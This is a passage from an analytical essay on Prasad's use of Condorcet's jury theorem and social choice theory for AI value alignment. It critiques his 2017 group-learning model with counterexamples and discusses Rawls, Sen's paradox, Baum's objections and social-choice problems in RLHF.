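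It is also risky to read "perfect knowledge" into the *Sketch*. Keith Michael Baker, who translated the edition of the Tenth Epoch that Prasad cites (Condorcet 2004, *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*), warns that "perfectibility" suggests absolute perfection more strongly in current English than it did in eighteenth-century French, and he usually prefers "betterment".

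Condorcet wrote both a theorem about the accuracy of groups and a theory of accelerating progress. Prasad makes a reasonable case that they belong together, but the mathematical model that joins them is Prasad's own, from 2017.

### Why the *Sketch* has no mathematics

If the jury theorem was the basis of the *Sketch*, its absence from the book needs explaining. Prasad answers that Condorcet wrote for general readers and that mathematics would have put many of them off. Condorcet was also in danger. The revolutionary government issued a warrant for his arrest on 8 July 1793, the historian Lorraine Daston recounts, and he drafted the *Sketch* during nine months in hiding in Paris. He fled on 25 March 1794 for fear of endangering his host, and was found dead in a prison cell two days later. He had meant the *Sketch* to introduce a larger work, for which he had promised proofs. Prasad also notes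 that Condorcet seems never to have solved the problem of majority cycles.

These reasons explain well why the book lacks mathematics, but they don't show that the missing proofs would have used the jury theorem. Condorcet also worked on insurance and the mathematics of life expectancy, and he discusses those applications directly in the Tenth Epoch.

### The reply to Malthus

Thomas Malthus wrote his essay on population partly against the *Sketch*. One of his objections was that past improvement doesn't prove that improvement will continue without limit. Malthus made this point about Condorcet's hopes for the human body and lifespan, but Prasad treats it as an objection to the growth of knowledge as well. Prasad replies that critics such as Malthus rarely read Condorcet's mathematical work, which offers a reason for the growth and not just a trend. This answers only part of the objection,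 because the jury theorem assumes that voters are honest, independent and better than chance, and Malthus could still ask why anyone should expect them to remain so.

The other objection was that if an explosion of knowledge needs ever more voters, limits on food will eventually stop it. Condorcet had considered such limits but thought they were remote. He also thought that by the time they mattered, people would see it as their duty to give their children happiness and not merely existence. Malthus, in *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, replied that the limit was not remote, since population had always pressed against the food supply. He dismissed the idea of limiting births as a suggestion of promiscuity or "something else as unnatural".

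Prasad answers that a group can become more accurate without growing. With 101 voters, increasing p from 0.6 to 0.7 raises the majority's accuracy from 0.979 to more than 0.9999. He is right, and this removes the need for endless population growth, but it doesn't address Malthus's fear that hunger and misery would prevent the improvements in education that a higher p depends on. Prasad acknowledges that Malthus did not know of the jury theorem and was not attacking it.

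### The 2017 model

Prasad built his model to show how a fixed group could keep improving. The voters consider a series of true-or-false statements, one at a time. (He uses approval voting, which here amounts to a yes-or-no vote on each.) All of them have the same accuracy p, which changes after every vote:

- If the majority is right, p becomes p × q.
- If the vote is tied, p stays the same.
- If the majority is wrong, p becomes p/q.

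The number q, which is always greater than 1, measures how strongly a result affects later judgment. It can differ from vote to vote and depend on all the earlier results. The idea is that true conclusions help people reach more true ones, while false conclusions make later mistakes more likely.

With three voters, p = 0.6 and q = 1.1, the majority is right with probability 0.648. If it is right, p rises to 0.66, and otherwise p falls to about 0.545. The expected value of p after the vote is 0.648 × 0.66 + 0.352 × 0.545, or about 0.620, so the group improves on average.

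This holds in general. If a is the probability of a correct majority and c the probability of a wrong one, the expected change in p is p(q − 1)(a − c/q). When p is above one half, a is larger than c, which is larger than c/q, so the change is positive.

One mistake could still push p below one half, where majorities are more often wrong than right. With three voters, p = 0.52 and q = 1.1, an error lowers p to 0.473, and the next vote lowers its expected value further. Prasad rules this out by requiring q to be less than 2p, which keeps p/q above one half. He also requires q to be less than 1/p, so that p × q stays below 1. The first limit is stricter when p is below about 0.707, and the second is stricter when p is above it.

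His assumption is strong because it means that no false conclusion ever leaves the voters worse than chance on the next question, and a mistaken theory can do that. Voters who learn from the same past verdicts also come to share the same errors, which makes their independence harder to maintain as the series goes on.

### Does the group approach certainty?

Prasad states as a theorem that if p starts above one half and q stays within these limits, the expected value of p tends to 1 as the number of statements grows. He writes that it can be proved "using algebra" but doesn't print a proof. The theorem is false as stated, as the two counterexamples below show. They are not in his paper, but they are easy to check.

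The expected value of p rises with every vote, but it can keep rising forever and still stay well below 1. If p starts at 0.6 and q is 1 + 0.1/2ⁱ at the i-th vote (1.05, then 1.025, then 1.0125 and so on), every condition of the theorem is met, whatever the results of the votes. Yet the product of all the values of q is only about 1.103. Even a group that gets every statement right never reaches an accuracy of 0.67, because it learns less and less from each success.

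Even if learning does not fade with time, a group can get stuck near chance. Let q equal p + 1/2 whenever p is below 0.7, which again satisfies the conditions. A group with p = 0.52 then has q = 1.02. A correct majority raises p to about 0.530, and a wrong one on the next statement lowers it to about 0.515. Together, the success and the error cut the group's advantage over chance by about a quarter, from 0.020 to 0.015, and their order makes almost no difference. When p is near one half, successes and errors are almost equally common, so the advantage tends to shrink. Some groups escape and do well, which is how the average can keep rising, but others have a real chance of never recovering, and this keeps the average below 1.

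Setting a fixed minimum for q wouldn't repair the theorem. If p starts at 0.6 and must stay above 0.5, the product of the q values over an unbroken run of errors can't exceed 1.2, so q must approach 1. A correct version would need a more delicate condition on how learning slows near chance and recovers afterwards. Prasad's result for a single vote, that a group better than chance can expect to improve, is still sound.

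### The institutions Prasad infers

Prasad offers the model as a proof of concept and admits that it is "crude". Real voters differ in knowledge, influence each other and sometimes lie. He thinks the assumptions are still useful because they indicate that institutions would have to encourage altruism, honesty, independence and education.

Prasad adds altruism to the theorem's conditions because a group that is good at finding the truth could use its knowledge to do harm. Even voters who share a good purpose may not vote honestly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a juror on a panel of nine who believes the defendant is guilty. Her vote matters only if the other eight are split four to four, and in that case four competent colleagues think the defendant is innocent. She may therefore vote to acquit to help the jury reach the right verdict. If all nine reason this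 way, they acquit someone they all believe is guilty. The problem may be less common in practice than in theory, because her reasoning depends on the others voting sincerely and many people prefer to say what they think.

Prasad gives contract law as an example of an institution that encourages honesty. He mentions a free press, free schooling and Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting as aids to knowledge. To protect independence, he likes Condorcet's proposal that large populations vote by post, since voters who met in assemblies would form parties and stop thinking for themselves. Postal voting was a better safeguard when news travelled slowly. Today voters can stay at home and still all follow the same commentator, which Prasad recognises as the "expert independence problem".

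Condorcet also wanted everyone to have the vote, regardless of race or sex, and Prasad notes that this increases n, the number of voters. More voters do not always make a group more accurate, though. If two people who are each right 60 percent of the time join an expert who is right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right only 79 percent of the time. There are better arguments for universal suffrage, such as fairness and the difficulty of knowing who the experts are.

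Discussion is another hard case because it can spread knowledge but also produce groupthink. Prasad wants researchers to find out which conditions lead to each, and whether polling people during a discussion helps them or hardens their opinions too early.

Such questions quickly become too complex to solve exactly. Even among ten voters there are 90 possible one-way influences, and so 2⁹⁰ possible patterns of who influences whom. In 2019 Prasad therefore called for using algorithmic game theory, which combines computer science with the study of strategic behaviour, to find approximate solutions. He knew of no work that had applied it to groups whose members depend on each other's judgments. His later talk for the Foresight Institute adds little technical detail. In its summary, he calls these groups "Condorcet multiagent systems" and says that finding the best solution is "probably intractable",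 so policymakers need rules of thumb that are good enough. He also suggests that the ideas deserve a book.

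## Using social choice to align AI with human values

Prasad's main work on AI is his 2018 chapter, "Social Choice and the Value Alignment Problem". According to the abstract, he reviews the main theorems of social choice and builds a framework that combines approval voting with a "four-stage sequence" from the philosopher John Rawls and Kenneth Arrow. He also asks what background conditions should hold when people vote on how an AI behaves.

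Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) quotes Prasad's conclusion that, since people disagree about ethics, "social choice is a necessary tool to address the value alignment problem". "Necessary" is too strong, because developers could program in their own ethical theory regardless of public opinion. The conclusion follows only if it would be wrong for them to impose their views on everyone else. Many people accept that premise, but it is a moral view, and using a vote to justify it would be circular.

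### The four-stage sequence

Rawls set out the sequence in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people designing a society in four steps and learning more at each one. The table's last column is only an illustration, using an AI system that schedules operations for a hospital.

| Stage | What people decide | What they know | Possible use for an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | Basic principles of justice | General facts about human societies, but nothing about themselves or their own society | Every patient's life counts equally |
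| Constitutional convention | A constitution that protects basic liberties | General facts about their society, but not their place in it | The system never overrides a patient's refusal, and the public votes on its policies |
| Legislation | Laws and policies | All the relevant social and economic facts, but still not their own place | A rule for ordering the waiting list |
| Application | Particular cases | Everything | A date for one patient's operation |

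The restrictions on knowledge stop people from tailoring the rules to suit themselves. Suppose 60 percent of patients need minor operations and 40 percent need major ones. In a real approval vote, the 60 percent might approve only a rule that puts minor operations first. People who didn't know which operation they would need would worry about ending up in the 40 percent.

Rawls's stages are points of view for judging institutions, whereas approval voting counts the ballots of real people who know their own interests. The two fit together most naturally if the constitution sets limits and voters choose among policies within them. Gabriel's description of the chapter is consistent with this. He says Prasad has the AI embody "tiers of decision-making authority" and has people settle its principles through something like voting and discussion, so the system doesn't have to add up everyone's preferences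 continuously. According to one reader, Prasad also wants decisions at the highest stages to be the most reliable. That is sensible because a bad constitution can harm every patient, while a scheduling error harms one.

The first stage is the hardest to use because nobody has ever been in the original position, and experts disagree about what people there would choose. Rawls thought they would give priority to the worst off. The economist John Harsanyi, using a similar thought experiment, concluded that they would maximise average utility. A developer would have to choose between these answers before any vote took place.

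### Sen's paradox

The abstract also lists a 1970 result by the economist Amartya Sen. He showed that two modest requirements can conflict: that each person should have the final say over some private matter, and that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too.

Sen's example has one copy of a racy novel and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it.

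| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Whether Prude or nobody reads the book is Prude's private business, so "nobody" should beat "Prude". Whether Lewd or nobody reads it is Lewd's business, so "Lewd" should beat "nobody". But both prefer "Prude" to "Lewd". These three judgments form a cycle, so any option the group picks violates either someone's private choice or their unanimous preference.

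An AI instructed to always respect both private choices and unanimous preferences therefore cannot always do so. Greater intelligence would not help, because the conflict is logical. Its designers have to decide which requirement takes priority. If they put private choices first, Lewd gets the book, although both people would have preferred Prude to have it. If they put unanimity first, the AI makes Prude read a book he doesn't want to read.

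Another response is to ignore preferences about other people's private lives. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* includes these "nosy preferences" among the problems that link social choice to AI alignment. If we ignore them, Lewd again gets the book, but someone has to decide which preferences are nosy. A preference about how a neighbour treats his children seems harder to dismiss than one about what he reads.

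Prude and Lewd could also make a contract in which Prude reads the book and Lwed does not. This fits Prasad's idea of consent, but an AI enforcing the contract would have to monitor what Lewd reads.

Approval voting doesn't remove the conflict either. If each person approves of his first two choices, "Prude reads it" wins with two approvals, and Prude loses control over his own reading. A constitution could exclude private reading from the vote, which is a good reason to combine approval voting with the four stages. However, both people would like the resulting outcome less.

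### Moral claims as probabilities

Prasad's other proposal concerns the status of moral claims. In his *AI Magazine* article, he writes that science today implicitly treats mathematical and empirical statements as true or false but denies that moral claims can be either. This makes it hard to say what an aligned AI should be getting right. He reads Condorcet as holding instead that all three kinds of claim have probabilities of being true. On this view, an individual scientist can verify a theorem with very high probability and a physical law with high probability, but a moral claim only with low probability. Under the right background conditions, combining many people's judgments could raise the probability of some moral claims to a relatively high level.

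As with any use of the jury theorem, this works only if individual judgment is better than chance. A majority of 101 is right about 84 percent of the time if "low" means a 0.55 probability of being right, but only about 2 percent of the time if it means 0.4.

A vote count doesn't show whether voters are more likely to be right or wrong. Suppose a moral claim is as likely to be true as false before the vote, and it wins by 56 votes to 45. The claim is then about 90 percent likely to be true if each voter has a 55 percent chance of being right, but about 1 percent likely if each has a 40 percent chance. A large majority doesn't settle the question either, because groups whose members are right 60 percent of the time produce large majorities as often as groups whose members are right 40 percent of the time.

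Researchers can check people's weather forecasts against what happened, but they have no agreed answers against which to check moral judgments. They could test people on questions that now seem settled, such as slavery, but the answers would come from present-day moral judgment, which is what the test is supposed to check. Prevailing moral judgment can also be wrong. Condorcet argued for women's suffrage, but the revolutionary assemblies never granted it.

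Majorities can also contradict themselves when they vote on related claims one at a time. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three people evaluating an AI's answer. All three agree that the AI should give the answer if and only if it is both safe and helpful.

| | Is it safe? | Is it helpful? | Should the AI give it? |
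|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluator 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Evaluator 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's votes can be inconsistent even when each evaluator's votes are consistent. This is a problem for any plan to build an AI's ethics from separate yes-or-no votes on moral claims, and approval voting doesn't solve it. When the votes on the reasons conflict with the vote on the conclusion, someone has to decide which should count.

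Prasad responds to doubts about the theory by saying that "one doesn't have to believe Condorcet's ontology" to use it as a practical way of resolving value alignment, and he refers readers to the 2018 chapter for a fuller discussion. His reply has some merit. A designer who doubts that moral truths exist could still treat the size of a majority as a measure of confidence, and have the AI avoid irreversible actions that only a narrow majority supports.

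But without moral truths, voters have no probability of being right, so the jury theorem gives no reason to trust their verdict. The designer would need another reason to follow it, such as fairness or consent, which may be a good reason but does not make a moral claim more likely to be true.

### Baum's objection

Seth Baum, who spoke in Prasad's Berkeley series, argues that there is no single set of social values for an AI to discover. Designers who want an AI to follow society's values, according to Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, must first make three decisions:

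- Standing: whose values count.
- Measurement: how to find out what those values are.
- Aggregation: how to combine them.

Deciding who has standing, meaning whose values count, is difficult. About a quarter of people alive are under 15, and elections exclude them. Future generations could vastly outnumber the present one, but they can't vote. Baum also considers animals and AI systems. AI systems pose a special problem because people can copy them. If 1,000 humans divide 600 to 400 on a question, 201 copies of an AI that agrees with the minority would reverse the result.

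How values are measured can matter just as much. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future compared with the present. The annual discount rates ranged from −6 percent to infinity. At −6 percent, a benefit of 100 units ten years from now is worth about 186 units today, and at an infinite rate it is worth nothing. People's behaviour may also conflict with their opinions. If an environmentalist drives fast, a self-driving car would learn something different from her driving than from her answers to a questionnaire.

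An approval ballot is one such measuring device, so choosing it settles part of the measurement question as well as the aggregation question.

Designers can't leave these decisions to the vote, because those decisions determine how the vote works. Baum's example is women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere began with a vote by men. Baum also finds the argument that crowds are wise circular. Showing that a crowd gives better moral answers requires a standard of what is better, and that standard can't be the crowd's own opinion. This is the same problem as the missing answer key for the jury theorem.

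Prasad recognised that a process needs legitimacy, but that someone must impose values in order to design it. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, credits him with naming this the "democratic imposition problem". The four-stage sequence seems to be an attempt to address it, since it requires designers to justify the rules from a point of view that favours nobody. This makes their choices easier to criticise and defend, but they still have to decide who takes part in the imagined convention. Animals, for example, are not parties to Rawls's original position.

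Baum's objection also applies to other approaches. A developer who programs an AI with a utilitarian theory must still decide whether animals and future people count. Baum concludes that these questions may matter more than whether an AI uses social choice.

### Manipulating the vote

The 2024 paper adds that people could change the values an AI is trying to follow. In Baum's most extreme case, one country builds a powerful AI that follows the values of everyone alive, a second country kills the first country's population, and the AI then follows the values of the survivors. Less violent methods include giving a say only to one's allies, asking loaded questions, drawing voting districts to favour one side, and hacking the system.

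Baum thinks most earlier work on AI and social choice overlooked this danger, though he notes that Prasad had briefly discussed tactical, or strategic, voting. According to the same reader's account of the chapter, Prasad suggested using chance to discourage it. The simplest rule of this type draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice. Nobody gains by lying, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn. But if the three friends choosing a pizza used this rule, the one who eats only cheese would go hungry two times out of three. The rule encourages honest voting but loses the broad acceptance that Prasad wants from approval voting.

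Prasad's background conditions offer some protection against other kinds of manipulation, because well-informed, independent voters are harder to mislead with loaded questions. The conditions don't help people who have no vote or who are dead. Baum also defines manipulation so broadly that it can include teaching ethics, which he considers a good form of it. Prasad's proposals for schools and a free press also aim to change how people vote. Baum argues that designers need a separate ethical standard to tell good influence from bad, and that they can't derive this standard from the values it is meant to protect.

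### Would a superintelligence need votes?

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor made a different criticism in a review of *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2018), the collection that contains Prasad's chapter. The reviewer wrote that a superintelligent AI could estimate how much each person would gain from each option, which is better evidence than a vote. It could also arrange deals that at least 95 percent of people would normally accept. When a vote was unavoidable, it could usually limit the choice to two options, where Arrow's theorem doesn't apply. The reviewer concluded that Prasad had no clear reason for applying voting theory to superintelligence.

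This is a fair complaint about the ballot as a source of information, since a very capable AI could learn far more about people than a list of approvals reveals. But the AI would still have to compare one person's gains with another's, which is an aggregation problem. Offering only two options would also let the AI steer the result, much as whoever sets the order of voting can in Condorcet's cycle. The reviewer's standard of 95 percent acceptance is close to Prasad's idea that a good decision is one most people can consent to.

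### Social choice in training language models

When Prasad wrote, these questions were mostly about future systems. They became practical with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way of training chatbots. People say which of two responses they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences by scoring responses, then adjust the chatbot to produce responses that score well. The method usually assumes that one underlying standard explains everyone's choices and treats disagreement as noise.

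Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applied Arrow's theorem to this method. The position paper by Conitzer and colleagues grew out of a December 2023 workshop at Berkeley and set out a broader programme. Its twelve authors include Stuart Russell and Rachel Freedman of CHAI and Wes Holliday of Berkeley's philosophy department. They argue, much as Prasad does in his chapter, that alignment needs social choice because people disagree, but they do not cite him.

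Conitzer and colleagues point out that some standard forms of RLHF implicitly use the Borda count, which is very sensitive to near-duplicates. Suppose 52 of 100 raters prefer response A to response B. Now add a slightly worse rewording of B, which every rater places just below B. A gets 104 points, B gets 148 and the rewording gets 48, so B wins. This matters for chatbots, which can easily generate many similar answers. Approval voting avoids the problem as long as raters' approvals stay fixed.

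The paper proposes having a group of people rank the responses to each prompt, then using an explicit voting rule to combine their rankings before training continues. Alternatively, developers could train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate a response, then combine the predicted ratings of a representative sample. Conitzer and colleagues mention approval as one possible form of feedback but do not single it out as Prasad does.

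They also show how raters could cheat. If two people give a response 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3, the average is 5. The third rater can lower the average to 4 by reporting 0. The median is 6 either way, so a system that used medians would remove this incentive.

In 2023, Anthropic ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI that came closer to Prasad's constitutional stage. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted to agree or disagree with each one, much as on an approval ballot. Anthropic then trained a model on principles that had support across groups with different opinions.

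Later work has mostly examined how well the training methods combine preferences. Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that standard methods for learning scores from comparisons can violate basic requirements of social choice, including respect for unanimous preferences. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang studied how far a trained model can fall short of the highest possible average user satisfaction. In the worst case, RLHF did much worse than a method that looks for responses likely to win against any alternative. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, conclude that RLHF "largely sidesteps" the question of how to reconcile people's preferences and offers poor guarantees by the standards of social choice. These results support Prasad's premise that alignment needs an explicit way to combine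 views, but they are not evidence for approval voting in particular.

*Representative Social Choice* (2024) lists Prasad's chapter among applications of social choice to alignment. Kevin Baum (not Seth Baum) and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, cite it among proposals to treat machine ethics as a problem of combining people's views. Neither citation shows that Prasad influenced the methods developers use.

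Baum and Slavkovik are sceptical of such proposals. They argue that combining people's opinions moves moral decisions to another stage, often a less visible one. Their example is an AI moderator that must decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. The photograph shows a naked child, but it is also an important record of the war, and its subject, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, is still alive. People could vote on which of these facts matter, how much each should count, or simply whether the photograph stays up. As with the safe and helpful answer, the result may depend on which question they vote on. Someone also has to decide whether Phan Thi Kim Phúc's view should count for more than a stranger's.
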